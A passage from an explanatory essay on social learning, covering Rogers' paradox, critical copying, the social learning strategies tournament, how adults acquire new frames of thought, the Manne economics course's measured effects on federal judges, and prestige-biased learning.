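| Share who copy | Share in the right bay | A copier earns | Village average |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost nobody | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 83% | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
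| 95% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The first copiers do very well, because nearly everyone they could copy has just looked for the fish. Other villagers see this and start copying too. (Among snerdwumps, copying spreads by natural selection, since those who do better leave more offspring.) Copying spreads until it does no better than learning alone, which happens when b(1 − u)q = b − c. With these numbers 0.9q = 0.6, so q is 0.67 and p is 0.83. The average villager then earns 0.6, the same as in a village where no one copies, because copying saves the village a third of a unit per head in searching but loses it the same amount in fish.

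In Rogers's own version there are two possible environments and the wrong behaviour does harm, but the share of copiers is the same. Slower change doesn't raise the average either. If the fish move only once in a hundred seasons, more than 98% of the village ends up copying and the average is still 0.6. Copying starts only if u is smaller than c. Otherwise searching takes too little effort for anyone to risk out-of-date information.

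The village would do best, averaging about 0.71 each, if roughly 56% of its members copied. It can't stay there, because at that point a copier earns 0.8 and a learner 0.6, so any learner would gain by switching to copying. *Model 18*, an online tutorial that simulates the model on a computer, compares copiers to what ecologists call scroungers, birds that eat food other birds have found.

### Why researchers call it a paradox

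Rogers was writing about a dispute over sociobiology, the attempt to explain social behaviour by natural selection. Many people assumed that if natural selection produced the capacity for culture, culture must on average help those who have it. His model is a counterexample in which selection spreads copying until it does nobody any good. Rogers still thought that people could never have colonised so much of the world without culture, so he asked what the model had left out.

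Others called the result "Rogers' paradox" because it is hard to reconcile with the success of a species that copies so much. Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, see "nothing inherently paradoxical about it" beyond its conflict with many researchers' intuitions. They also rebuilt the model for a population in which old and young live side by side, and the average payoff was still no higher with copying than without it. They draw on earlier theory for the general rule that culture raises the average payoff only if it makes individual learning more accurate or reduces the payoff lost to it. In the fishing village it does neither, because learners always find the fish and always lose 0.4 by learning.

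Rogers named four things his model omitted. His copiers don't favour successful individuals, don't prefer useful behaviours, never improve what they have copied, and don't consider the quality of the available information when deciding how to learn. Each omission suggests a way of copying more selectively. Some of these ways concern whom to copy, such as prestigious people or the majority, and others concern when to copy and what to do afterwards.

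### Copying first and checking afterwards

The copiers who spend a whole season in an empty bay are unrealistic, because most fishers who came home with an empty net would look somewhere else. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) adds critical learners to the model, who copy first and learn alone only if the copied behaviour turns out badly.

Suppose that everyone in the village is a critical learner and that checking does not reduce earnings. Everyone was in the right bay last season, so a copied bay is right whenever the fish have stayed. In nine seasons out of ten, each villager earns 1. In the tenth, they all find empty nets, search, and earn 0.6. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, because each villager loses 0.4 to searching only when the fish have moved. In Rogers's village, news of the fish comes only from the learners, but here every villager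 who finds an empty net adds to what the village knows. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) therefore attributes the gain to the fact that "the check imports information".

The gain can be larger when learning alone is unreliable. In *Model 18*, individual learners have only a 50% chance of finding the right behaviour, and searching lowers their payoff by 0.2. In a village of such learners, half would be in the right bay and the average payoff would be 0.3. If everyone copied first and searched only after a failure, an average of about 91% would be in the right bay and the average payoff would be about 0.87. People keep last season's successes and search only where they failed, so the village gradually does better than any one person searching alone. In the simulation, critical learners almost completely replaced the other two types.

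Enquist and his colleagues found that the strategy always beats blind copying and usually beats learning alone. Once it is common, it also keeps the other strategies from spreading, unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very fast or copying takes much more effort than learning alone.

These results depend heavily on checking being free. In the village where everyone checks, a blind copier earns 0.9, because everyone they could copy was right last season. Checking therefore adds only 0.06 to each villager's payoff, and if the effort of checking subtracts more than that, some will leave it to the others. If the effort subtracts 0.1, the same equations show about 44% of the village copying blindly, and the average falls from 0.96 to 0.83. If it subtracts 0.24 or more, nobody gains by checking, and the average returns to 0.6.

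In practice, checking advice takes time and effort. Lightner and Hagen (2021), in *Acculturation and market integration are associated with greater trust*, described an example to Maasai herders in northern Tanzania. Somebody tells a herder that there is plenty of grass and water about a day's walk away. He can move his cattle there, ignore the advice or go and look first. A wasted trip would do him much less harm than driving his herd to dry ground, but he would still have to make the walk.

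### The social learning strategies tournament

Models like these compare a few strategies that their inventors thought of. To test many more, Rendell and colleagues offered a €10,000 prize for the best computer program for deciding when to copy (*Why Copy Others?*, 2010). They received 104 entries, mostly from academics.

Each simulation had 100 agents and 100 possible behaviours. Every behaviour had its own payoff, usually modest and occasionally large, and the payoffs changed at random from time to time. In each round an agent's program chose one of three moves:

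- **Innovate:** the agent learned the exact payoff of a random behaviour it did not yet know.
- **Observe:** the agent saw what one or more other agents were doing and roughly what they earned. It sometimes got the behaviour or the payoff wrong.
- **Exploit:** the agent performed a behaviour it knew and collected the payoff.

Agents earned only when they played Exploit, so they earned nothing in rounds spent learning. They had a 1 in 50 chance of dying in each round. Those with higher average earnings were more likely to have offspring, which usually inherited the parent's program. The programs first competed in pairs, and the ten best then competed together under many settings for the rate of change and the size of copying errors.

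Discountmachine, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap of Queen's University in Canada, won both stages. It learned almost entirely by observing, as did the runner-up. The organisers had not expected this. Innovating took no more time than observing and gave exact information, while 53% of the observations in the first stage taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour. Rendell and his colleagues then rewrote discountmachine so that it could learn only by innovating, and it came last of the ten.

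Copying did so well because agents generally performed the best behaviour they knew. Copiers therefore got behaviour that had already been selected, whereas innovators got a random draw. The tournament's payoffs followed an exponential distribution, in which the best of two random behaviours is worth on average 1.5 times the mean, and the best of five about 2.3 times. When the researchers changed the simulation so that copiers no longer benefited from this selection, copying did badly. When copiers did benefit from it, copying did well even if they learned nothing about the payoff of what they saw.

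The best programs also spent few rounds learning, and did most of that learning just after their earnings dropped, a sign that the environment had changed. Discountmachine gave less weight to older information, and discounted it faster when it estimated that payoffs were changing quickly. Rogers had left this kind of timing, among other things, out of his model.

Rogers's result still partly held. The better a program did in the tournament, the lower its average payoff tended to be when it was the only program in the population, so the winners partly relied on other programs' discoveries. Among the ten finalists, more copying still went with a slightly higher average payoff, while among weak programs it went with a much lower one. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) stress the role of copying mistakes in a follow-up analysis, *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural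 knowledge*. In a population that never innovates, new behaviours can enter only when somebody copies wrongly, and once the researchers removed those errors, heavy copying lowered the average payoff.

The behaviours in this tournament were simple, and agents could not improve the ones they copied. In *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024) ran another tournament in which knowledge could accumulate. They concluded that complex products of many people's improvements favour "blind copying" and "hyper-credulity". This result fits the manioc example better than the fishing village, and it suggests that checking may become less useful as a practice gets too complex for one person to judge.

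### Whether anyone can tell what works

In the first tournament, agents always knew what payoff they got from a behaviour when they performed it. An agent could copy blindly and still do well because the agent it copied had already compared payoffs. Critical learners also need to know payoffs, but they do the comparing themselves. Copying improves results only if someone in the chain of learners can tell whether the behaviour works.

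People who copy a solution don't need to know why it works, as the wheel experiment in Lille suggested, but they do need to see its results. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* describes contests where entrants could see how well each entry had scored. This made it easy to copy the best one and work from there, and most of them did. According to *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, copying based on payoffs filters out poor solutions when the payoffs are immediate and accurate, but improvement is slower when they are noisy or delayed.

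None of these studies tested frames, so extending their results to frames is an inference. Suppose a young woman in the village learns both a fishing method and a political outlook from her father. She can judge the method by evening, when she compares her catch with that of the next boat, and if it is poor for several weeks, she can try something else. The outlook might be that the government should leave the fishing industry alone, and she votes accordingly for thirty years. The effects of the policy arrive late, if her side wins at all, and they are mixed up with the weather, the price of fuel and everyone else's decisions. She also can't compare her village with an otherwise identical one that voted differently. In the model's terms, checking the fishing method costs her almost nothing, while checking the outlook probably costs far more than 0.24.

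The filter that helped copiers in the tournament is also weaker for outlooks. Her father may have tried several fishing methods and kept the one that caught most, but he is unlikely to have chosen his politics that way. Outlooks do have one quick and reliable payoff, which is how friends and neighbours respond to them. Copying could therefore spread outlooks that make people welcome, whether or not those outlooks are accurate. Rogers warned that his model suits farming and foraging better than social behaviour, where success depends on what other people are doing.

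Many frames fall between these extremes. Someone who learns to think in terms of voltage and current finds out within seconds whether the lamp lights. Some predictions from an economist's way of thinking about prices are tested within weeks of a bad harvest, while others, about long-run growth, may never get a clean test. People can also check a frame indirectly, for instance by comparing its predictions with those of rival frames. The inference applies most strongly to frames whose consequences are slow, and to the values inside a frame, because practical results such as a catch of fish can't show that a value is mistaken.

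The young woman may still do as well to keep her father's political outlook as to work out her own. Rogers's learners give up 0.4 and are certain to find the fish, but no amount of effort would guarantee her a correct political outlook, and she would have just as much trouble telling whether one she had invented worked. However, the popularity of her father's outlook in the village is much weaker evidence in its favour than the popularity of a particular net is for that net.

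## How adults take up a new frame

In the models of copying, a villager sees where somebody fished last season and goes there. An adult can copy a fishing spot in one step, but a frame takes longer to learn. The young woman in the village heard her father talk about the government for years before she first voted. Somebody who meets a new frame at forty already has many others, and has to build the new one out of them and fit it in with them.

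Philosophers have described this process more fully than experimenters have tested it. The best evidence outside the laboratory comes from American judges who spent two weeks learning economics.

### Building with concepts already held

Richard Ngo thinks people usually build a frame gradually from simpler concepts, skills and smaller frames, so a person who already has many of these will pick up new frames more easily. Someone who knows a lot of history, for example, will find it easier to follow a new way of thinking about modern society.

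The economic approach to law is a good illustration, because most of its parts are familiar to any lawyer. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) explain in *Ideas Have Consequences*, their study of judges, that under this approach a person should take a precaution against an accident if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose a shopkeeper could fit a rail beside a steep step for $1,000, and without it there is a 1 in 100 chance that a customer will fall and lose $50,000. The expected loss is $500, so the shopkeeper was not careless to leave the rail out. If the loss would be $200,000, the expected loss is $2,000 and the shopkeeper should have fitted the rail.

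A judge already has the concepts of precaution, risk and damages. The new frame adds a relation between them and a habit of asking for the numbers.

### Familiar words in unfamiliar uses

According to Ngo, new frames often seem confused or nonsensical at first because they interpret familiar concepts differently. For example, electrical engineers, biologists and meteorologists understand "electricity" differently, and there may be hardly any specific claims about it that matter to all three.

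To a lawyer, a breach of contract is a broken promise. Economists who write about law have a theory of "efficient breach", a term that may sound contradictory to the lawyer. Suppose a seller has agreed to sell a machine for $10,000 to a buyer who values it at $12,000, and then someone else offers $15,000. The seller can take the better offer and pay the first buyer $2,000 for the lost gain. The seller keeps $13,000 instead of $10,000, the first buyer is no worse off, and the machine goes to the person who values it most. On this theory, the law should make the seller compensate the first buyer but not punish the seller further.

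A lawyer who asks only who broke their word will reject the theory at its first line. To understand it, the lawyer has to set that question aside for a while and ask where the machine ends up. Ngo describes this as stepping far enough outside one's existing frames to understand the new one on its own terms. He adds that people often feel a strong urge to defend their existing frames and interpret the evidence to fit them. He advises keeping track of at least two frames during any disagreement, which doesn't require giving up either.

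*Imaginative Frames for Scientific Inquiry* (Camp, 2020) distinguishes this kind of imagination from make-believe. In make-believe, people imagine things they know are not there. When they try on a frame, they keep their assumptions about the subject fixed and look at it differently, as with the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. The lawyer doesn't have to imagine a different contract, or a world in which promises don't matter.

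Neither Ngo nor Camp offers experimental evidence that learners need this step, and some frames probably require very little of it. A person who has never thought about electric circuits has no rival view to suspend. The step matters most for people who already know a subject well, such as judges.

### Learning from worked problems

A person can want to think with a frame and still be unable to, as Camp's example of a student first meeting Feynman diagrams shows. Similarly, someone looking at the well-known drawing that shows either an old woman or a young one may see only the young one. Explaining that the young woman's necklace is the old woman's mouth may help them see the old woman, but no single hint is sure to work. Camp adds that a new way of seeing sometimes "clicks" suddenly and sometimes dawns gradually, and that people can help it along by directing their attention to particular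 features.

In the postscript he added to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1969, Thomas Kuhn described science students who read a chapter, feel that they have understood it, and then cannot solve the problems at the end. He thought students get past this point by solving problems, because that is how they learn much of what the theory means. The usual view is that they have already learned the theory and the problems give them practice in applying it.

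His example was Newton's second law, which says that force equals mass times acceleration, or *F* = *ma*. For a falling stone with no air resistance, the force is the stone's weight, *mg*, and the law becomes

*mg* = *ma*

so the stone accelerates at *g*. For a pendulum of length *l* that hangs at an angle *θ* from the vertical, only part of the weight acts along the path of the swing. The law becomes

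−*mg* sin *θ* = *ml* × (the rate at which the angular speed changes)

where the minus sign means that the force pulls the weight back towards the middle. Nothing in *F* = *ma* tells a student how to get from one equation to the other. The student has to see the pendulum as another case of what happened with the stone, and to pick out the force, the mass and the acceleration accordingly. Kuhn called such shared, solved problems exemplars, and he thought that students who work through enough of them come to see new situations as their teachers do.

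He argued that scientists also extend their subject this way. Galileo learned to see a ball that rolls down one slope and up another as something like a pendulum. Christiaan Huygens worked out how a real, solid pendulum swings by treating it as many tiny pendulums joined together. Daniel Bernoulli then found the speed of water flowing from a hole in a tank by treating the water as something like Huygens's pendulum.

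Kuhn relied on history and on how physicists train, and he did not compare students who solved problems with students who only read. His account explains why an expert cannot teach a frame just by listing statements. It applies less clearly to subjects without agreed solutions. A physics student can look up the answer to a pendulum problem, but a politics student who works through the causes of a revolution will find several answers, each the exemplar of a different school.

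### Finding where a frame stops

A learner who has just mastered a frame tends to apply it too widely. The physics of falling objects is a good place to observe this. Most people start out thinking that heavier things fall faster. In physics lessons they learn Galileo's principle that all objects fall at the same rate, which is true only without air. In air, an object of mass *m* that falls at speed *v* accelerates at

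*g* − *k* *v*² *A* / *m*

where *A* is its area seen from below and *k* depends on its shape and on the density of the air. If two balls have the same size but one weighs ten times as much, then at any given speed the air slows the light ball ten times as strongly. The heavy ball therefore lands first, as the untrained person expected.

In *An understanding of falling bodies across schooling and experience* (2023), Potvin, Chastenay and colleagues asked 953 people with different amounts of education which of two objects would land first, with and without air. Some mistaken ideas had less influence on people with more training, but others had more influence. Potvin and colleagues think that physics teachers in schools and colleges hold some of these ideas themselves and have probably helped to spread them. Even the researchers who wrote a diagnostic test in 1983 made a mistake. Their answer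 key said that a 5-pound ball and a 50-pound ball of the same size, dropped from a roof, land together, but air resistance makes the heavier ball land first.

Ngo expects many new frames to be straightforwardly compatible with old ones. With others, people have to learn when to use which frame, and he thinks they do so by exploring the edges of a frame. The theory of efficient breach works well for a contract for a machine, because $2,000 makes up for the lost gain. It works less well for a photographer who cancels on the morning of a wedding to take a better-paid job. A lawyer who has learned the theory but not its limits might treat the two cases alike.

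### An economics course for federal judges

The economic approach to law started at the edge of the American legal profession and became mainstream in the last decades of the twentieth century. It reached the courts partly through the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, which the legal scholar Henry Manne founded in 1976. The institute ran once or twice a year until 1998, and almost half of all federal judges attended.

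The course lasted two weeks (three in its early days) and was held at a beachside hotel. The organisers paid all expenses, mostly with money from businesses and conservative foundations, and invited the judges' families. According to a newspaper report, 19 judges on an early course had classes six days a week, sometimes from nine in the morning until ten at night. Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson were among the lecturers, and the topics included supply and demand, property rights, monopoly, regulation and basic statistics.

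The effect is hard to measure because judges who were already turning towards economics might have been the ones who signed up. Two things reduce this problem. The organisers admitted judges in the order they applied, and from 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, so when a judge attended depended partly on the queue. Ash and colleagues also compared each judge before and after the course, then compared that change with the change among judges on the same court who attended in other years.

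In an invented example, Judge A attends the course in 1980 and Judge B, on the same court, attends in 1984. Between 1979 and 1981, the share of A's votes that go against government agencies rises from 40% to 55%, while B's rises from 40% to 45%. The estimated effect of the course is the difference between the two rises, 10 percentage points. The comparison is fair only if A and B would otherwise have changed at the same rate. It helps that American courts assign most cases to judges more or less at random, so A did not simply get different cases after the course.

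The researchers used about 200,000 cases from the appeals courts and about a million criminal sentences from the trial courts. To measure economic language, they started from a list of terms such as "externality", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". Because such terms are rare in judicial opinions, they used a word embedding, a method that gives each word a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. They could then measure how close an opinion's language was to that of economics, even if the opinion contained none of the listed terms.

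The main results are below, with standard errors in brackets. As a rough guide, an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. The first column covers only the few years before and after the course, and the second covers all the years with data.

| Change after the course | Short run | All years |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language, in standard deviations | +0.36 (0.13) | +0.03 (0.10) |
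| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | +16 points (7) | +17 points (5) |
| Conservative votes in economic cases | +30 points (13) | +5 points (7) |
| Conservative votes in other cases | +6 points (7) | +3 points (5) |
| Any prison sentence, all crimes | +6 points (3) | |
| Any prison sentence, crimes other than drug crimes | +8 points (3) | |
| Any prison sentence, drug crimes | +5 points (5) | |

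The judges' opinions moved towards economic language by roughly a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much opinions ordinarily differ. The effect was clear for about three years and then faded. It was larger before 1987, when these ideas were still new to most judges. Later, judges who had never taken the course were learning the same ideas elsewhere, which may partly explain why the gap closed.

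Votes against the agencies that enforce labour and environmental law rose by 16 or 17 percentage points, and this change did not fade. Trial judges became more likely to send people to prison, but the rise for drug crimes was not statistically significant. A former director of the course said Friedman always opened his lectures with the legalisation of recreational drugs, which he supported.

The evidence on votes is weakest because, in three of the four versions of the analysis, judges were already moving towards voting against the agencies in the three years before they attended, so the course may have reinforced an existing shift. This earlier trend disappears when the researchers allow for how many of a judge's colleagues had attended, or for each judge's own long-term trend, but they say they cannot rule the problem out. Judges in the data also voted against these agencies about 87%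 of the time on average, which leaves little room for a rise of 16 points, so I trust the direction of this result more than its size.

The results also depend on the researchers' choice to weight each judge's year equally, however many cases the judge heard in it. If every case counts equally instead, the effects on language and on votes against agencies no longer hold up. They do hold up when the researchers weight judge-years equally but cap the most extreme weights. The 30-point rise in conservative votes is based on only 800 votes that experts coded by hand, and a separate analysis of about 100 antitrust cases was inconclusive.

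Ash and colleagues also calculated a persuasion rate, the share of people not already on a side whom a message persuades to join it. They used their smallest estimate of the course's effect on conservative votes in economic cases, 5 percentage points. Before the course, 46% of such votes were conservative, which left 54% open to persuasion, and 0.05 divided by 0.54 is about 9%. They compare this with estimates of 11.6% for the effect of Fox News on Republican voting and 19.5% for the effect of a ten-week newspaper subscription on Democratic voting. But the 5-point estimate has a standard error of 7, so the true rate could be zero, while the 30-point estimate would give a rate of 56%. The comparison shows little except that two weeks of lectures could matter without having an unusually large effect, because the people attending were judges.

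### A frame, a vocabulary or a set of conclusions

The judges might have acquired new words, new views about regulation, or a new way of looking at cases. New words alone would not explain the change in their votes. The change in their language was also fairly specific. Their written opinions did not become more like law journal articles, and they used no more statistical vocabulary than before, perhaps less, although statistics was on the syllabus. They seem to have taken up the concepts of economics without its methods for checking whether a concept fits the facts.

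It is harder to tell whether the judges learned a frame or a set of conclusions. Early writers on law and economics criticised labour and environmental regulation in particular, and the judges' votes changed on these same subjects. The lecturers were politically mixed, but one regular instructor recalled that the liberal economists taught topics "far from familiar to them", and that a liberal who teaches supply and demand "is hardly dangerous". The judges could have absorbed the view that regulation usually does more harm than good and applied it in later cases involving agencies.

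Some of the teaching does look like an attempt to pass on a frame. The economist Armen Alchian told the judges, "I'm trying to change your view of the world". He asked them to imagine a capsule that, when crushed, would clean all the air in Los Angeles, and said he would not crush it. Poor tenants in the smoggy parts of the city paid less rent because of the smog, and clean air would raise their rent by about $20 a month. This example works much like one of Kuhn's exemplars. A judge who has followed it may start to ask who will end up paying for any benefit. Alchian may have been wrong about the capsule, since the tenants would also get cleaner air for their $20.

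The frame alone cannot explain the direction of the sentencing results. The course hardly dealt with criminal law, which seems to support the idea that judges learned a frame and applied it to sentencing. Economists had argued that criminals are deterred by the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a judge who had learned to think this way might well give tougher sentences. But the same frame also includes the cost of prison to taxpayers and to prisoners' families, and the work that prisoners would otherwise do. Ash and colleagues say they could not predict in which direction economics would push sentences. Perhaps the outlook of the lecturers influenced the direction.

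The drug cases also do not show that Friedman's opinions influenced sentencing. The rise was 8 points for other crimes and 5 points for drug crimes. If the two estimates are independent, the difference of about 3 points has a standard error of about 6 points, so there may be no real difference.

The judges themselves said that the questions they asked had changed. Robert Carter, a trial judge who considered himself "a social progressive", thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy". But he credited the course with teaching him that social good has a price, and said he now weighed the cost against the gain. His is the clearest account of someone taking up part of a frame without its conclusions. However, it is also a tribute to the course's founder, and judges who got little out of the two weeks were less likely to write tributes.

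The evidence is therefore good that the judges gained more than a vocabulary, but weaker that they gained a frame. A better test would use cases in which economic reasoning supports regulation. The syllabus covered externalities (costs that fall on people outside a transaction), and a standard example is a factory that pollutes its neighbours' water. Judges who had learned to think like economists should have become more willing to side with the environmental agency in some such cases, while those who had learned only that regulation is costly should have voted against the agency every time. Ash and colleagues did not separate the cases this way.

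The judges also met these ideas after the course, because its organisers posted them reading material and invited them to later events. Judges who had attended at some point were more likely than others to hire law clerks, who often help to draft opinions, from the organisers' university. This fits the view that people take up frames gradually and with practice, but it means that two weeks in a classroom may have had a smaller effect than the estimates suggest.

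### What happens to the old frame

Learners who have accepted a new frame do not seem to lose the old one. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked 65 college students to judge 200 short statements as true or false, as quickly as they could. On half of the statements, a child's intuitive view and the scientific view agree. For example, "The moon revolves around the Earth" is true on both. On the other half they disagree, as with "The Earth revolves around the sun", which is scientifically true but looks false to anyone who watches the sky. The two kinds of statement were similarly worded and covered ten subjects, from fractions to evolution.

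The students took about 3.3 seconds to respond to statements on which the two views agree and 3.8 seconds to respond to the others, and they made more mistakes on the others in every subject. The larger version of the study, published in 2012, had 150 students and found a similar delay, which appeared for 86% of the 50 concepts tested.

Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think* raises the simpler explanation that people may learn counterintuitive facts less well, and so take longer to recall them. But the students who got the most answers right were especially slow on the counterintuitive statements. Biology professors, who surely know that plants are alive, also take longer to classify plants as living things than to do the same for animals.

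In *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, Shtulman and Harrington (2016) gave the same statements to 104 students and 48 older adults, whose average age was 65, to see whether the delay wears off. The students took 0.36 seconds longer over the counterintuitive statements and the older adults 0.69 seconds longer. The result shows that four more decades of life had not removed the old ideas. It does not show that those ideas get stronger with age, because older people were slower at everything and much of the difference came from fractions. The ten science professors in the older group were more accurate than everyone else, but their delay of 0.46 seconds was not reliably shorter than other people's. With only ten professors, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

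Most of the statements also fell outside any one professor's field. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* (Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by testing 25 physicists on physics. They got 96.3% of the answers right when intuition and science agreed, but 80.6% when the two disagreed. On those conflicting statements they were also about 0.6 seconds slower, and brain scans showed more activity in frontal areas that people use to hold back a response. The researchers concluded that the physicists probably still had the naive ideas and had to suppress them.

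A short lesson can lead people to choose the newer frame more often. Shtulman and Young, in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (2024), gave 138 students a seven-minute tutorial on either living things or matter. It explained the science and corrected common mistakes. Before the tutorial, the students were 10 percentage points less accurate on counterintuitive statements than on intuitive ones. Afterwards, the gap was 4 points on the subject they had studied. The tutorial did not reduce the extra time they took on counterintuitive statements. They seem to have still thought of both answers but become better at choosing between them.

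These experiments measure beliefs one statement at a time, and a frame is more than a set of beliefs. Shtulman and Harrington thought it unlikely that the conflicts are between isolated beliefs and not whole theories, partly because the delay showed up for most or all of the concepts within each subject. The old ideas they tested are also unusual, because people form them in childhood and everyday life keeps reinforcing them. The sun appears to move, and coats feel as if they produce heat. A lawyer's idea of a breach of contract goes back only to law school. It is reasonable to expect that this idea also survives an economics course, especially since the lawyer keeps using it at work, but these studies did not test frames acquired in adulthood.

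Keeping the old frame has advantages. Someone who entirely lost the idea that heavy things fall faster would be worse at predicting which of two balls will land first in air. *Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission* describes several ways people use two explanations of the same illness. They may apply each to a different part of the problem, hold both without connecting them, or join them into one account, as when someone says that a witch can put you in the way of viruses and germs. That person has learned the scientific explanation and used it to fill in a detail of the older one.

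### Brief framing in politics

Political scientists use "framing" to mean something much quicker than anything the judges went through. In a typical experiment, people read a short text that emphasises one side of an issue and then give their opinion. In James Druckman's *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), some people read an article that treated a planned Ku Klux Klan rally as a question of free speech, and others read one that treated it as a question of public safety. Readers of the free-speech version tended to be more willing to allow the rally when the article seemed to come from the *New York Times*, but the emphasis made no real difference when it seemed to come from the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid.

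*Real, but Limited* (2022), a meta-analysis by Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner, combined the results of well over a hundred experiments on political framing. Framing had medium-sized effects on people's attitudes and emotions, but almost none on their behavior. The effects on attitudes were smaller when people encountered competing frames, as they usually do in real political arguments.

The readers in such experiments probably do not acquire a new frame. They already cared about both free speech and public safety, and the article made one of these more prominent for a few minutes. In Camp's terms, it changed their characterization of this rally but not their general disposition to notice threats to speech. So the small effects are not evidence that people rarely take up new frames. The judges' course lasted far longer, gave them practice and changed decisions they made at work.

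Druckman's finding about the source also seems to apply to the judges. Ash and colleagues suggest that judges would have seen through openly biased teaching, and that economics persuaded them partly because the lecturers had academic reputations to protect. A judge who suspected a lecturer of favouring business could still learn from his analysis if the judge believed that the discipline's rules obliged lecturers to report inconvenient results.

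## Choosing whom to learn from

In Rogers's fishing village, copiers followed a random villager. A newcomer to a real harbour would look around first, and might go out with the boat that landed the most fish last week or with the skipper everyone else listens to. Rules for when to copy and whom are called social learning strategies. The main ones rely on different evidence, so they fail in different ways.

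| Strategy | What the learner goes by | In the village | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the skilled | How well a person performs | How cleanly she casts a net | A beginner may not know what a good cast looks like |
| Copying the successful | Results, or signs of them such as wealth | The size of his boat | He may have inherited the boat |
| Copying the prestigious | The attention and deference others freely give | The person others crowd round on the quay | The crowd may be wrong |
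| Copying the majority | How many people do each thing | The bay with the most boats | Most people may be out of date |
| Copying when uncertain | How sure the learner is | Following other boats only in fog | Those boats may be lost too |

The definitions of skill, success and prestige follow *Prestige-biased cultural learning* (Chudek, Heller and colleagues, 2012). Other researchers often use "success" to mean a person's score in a task, which is better evidence of skill than owning a big boat.

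Copying when uncertain is a rule about when to copy, so people can combine it with any of the other rules. In *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty*, 132 people estimated percentages and could revise their estimates after seeing a peer's. On average, they moved 37% of the way towards the peer's estimate, and further when their own information was poor. A confident peer also had more influence on people who were unsure. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* reports the same pattern in two more experiments and warns that people can exploit it by sounding confident.

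### Prestige as a second-hand cue

Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White set out the best-known theory of prestige in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). They distinguish it from dominance, the status people get by force or threats. Others give prestige freely, and the theory explains why they would. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015), in *The Big Man Mechanism*, describe three steps in its evolution:

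1. Once people could copy a skill in detail, it paid to be choosy about whom they copied. Natural selection therefore favoured learners who ranked possible teachers by how much they seemed to know.
2. The best teachers were scarce, so learners competed for them. They offered help, gifts, praise and deference in exchange for the chance to stay close and watch.
3. Other people could see these payments. A newcomer who could not tell a good hunter from a lucky one could still see whom the others followed, and start there.

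Prestige is a second-hand cue that takes little effort to use. The people gathered round a hunter may have watched a hundred hunts when a newcomer has watched only one. By copying the person they favour, the newcomer benefits from their experience without repeating it.

The same theory explains why prestige can spread to subjects the person has no special knowledge of. Henrich and colleagues imagine a girl who wants to hunt like the best hunter in her community. He leaves early, eats a lot of carrots, says a prayer before he shoots, puts charcoal on his face and adds a third feather to his arrows. She can't tell which of these habits matter, so she copies most of them. With practices as hard to understand as the manioc process, a learner who copied only the steps that made sense would do worse. The drawback is that people also pick up useless habits and listen to the hunter on matters unrelated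 to hunting. Among the Andaman Islanders, the anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown wrote, the opinion of a skilled and generous man carried more weight "on any subject", even against that of somebody older.

Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, suggest another explanation. Some traits, such as intelligence and self-discipline, help people succeed at many things, so somebody who excels in one field may well be better than average in others, which would make the extra deference partly reasonable. Either way, Jiménez and Mesoudi expect prestigious people to have the most influence within their own field.

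A frame is also a bundle of this kind. Someone who admires an economist's analysis of rent control can't easily tell which of the economist's concepts, habits and values make it good, and may adopt all of them. This would explain how the judges on the Manne course could have picked up an outlook on regulation along with price theory. Ash and his colleagues did not test this explanation, but some of the judges' lecturers were among the world's most famous economists.

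### Whether people use prestige, and whether it tracks skill

*The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people took an online quiz in groups of up to ten. The quiz had 100 two-choice questions on geography, art, languages and which of two things weighs more. For each question, people could answer it themselves or press "Ask Someone Else" and take the answer of a group member who had answered it. They earned $10 for taking part and another $20 for scoring over 85%. Of the 269 people who started, 225 finished.

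A player's prestige was the actual number of times others had copied them during the first 40 questions. For the other 60 questions, players who chose to copy also had to choose which kind of information to see about their group. Each group took one of three versions of the quiz. The last column gives the researchers' estimates converted into percentages, with 89% intervals.

| Version | Copiers saw in the first 40 questions | Choice in the last 60 | How often copiers chose to see prestige |
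|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Random player numbers | Player numbers or prestige | 83% (45 to 97) |
| Prestige | Scores | Player numbers or prestige | 96% (79 to 99) |
| Success | Scores | Scores or prestige | 3% (0 to 14) |

People clearly preferred scores to prestige when they could see both. When they couldn't see scores, they used prestige, and those who chose to see it copied the most-copied person about 98% of the time. This was sensible in the prestige version because earlier copiers had seen the scores and had mostly copied the best player.

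Brand and colleagues also conclude that people ignore prestige when it is uninformative, as in the control version, where it came from copying random numbers. Their evidence for this is weaker. The estimate of 83% suggests that many people preferred the uninformative cue too, but the interval is wide enough to include both a strong preference and none. People in the control groups did copy less, on 9% of the later questions compared with 13.5% in the prestige groups.

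A clear favourite, copied more than ten times, emerged in 16 of the 20 groups that could see scores early on, but in only 2 of the 10 control groups. The three best players in the experiment, who each scored over 90%, were all in control groups. Because nobody could see that they were good, they never became prestigious and were copied only two, three and five times.

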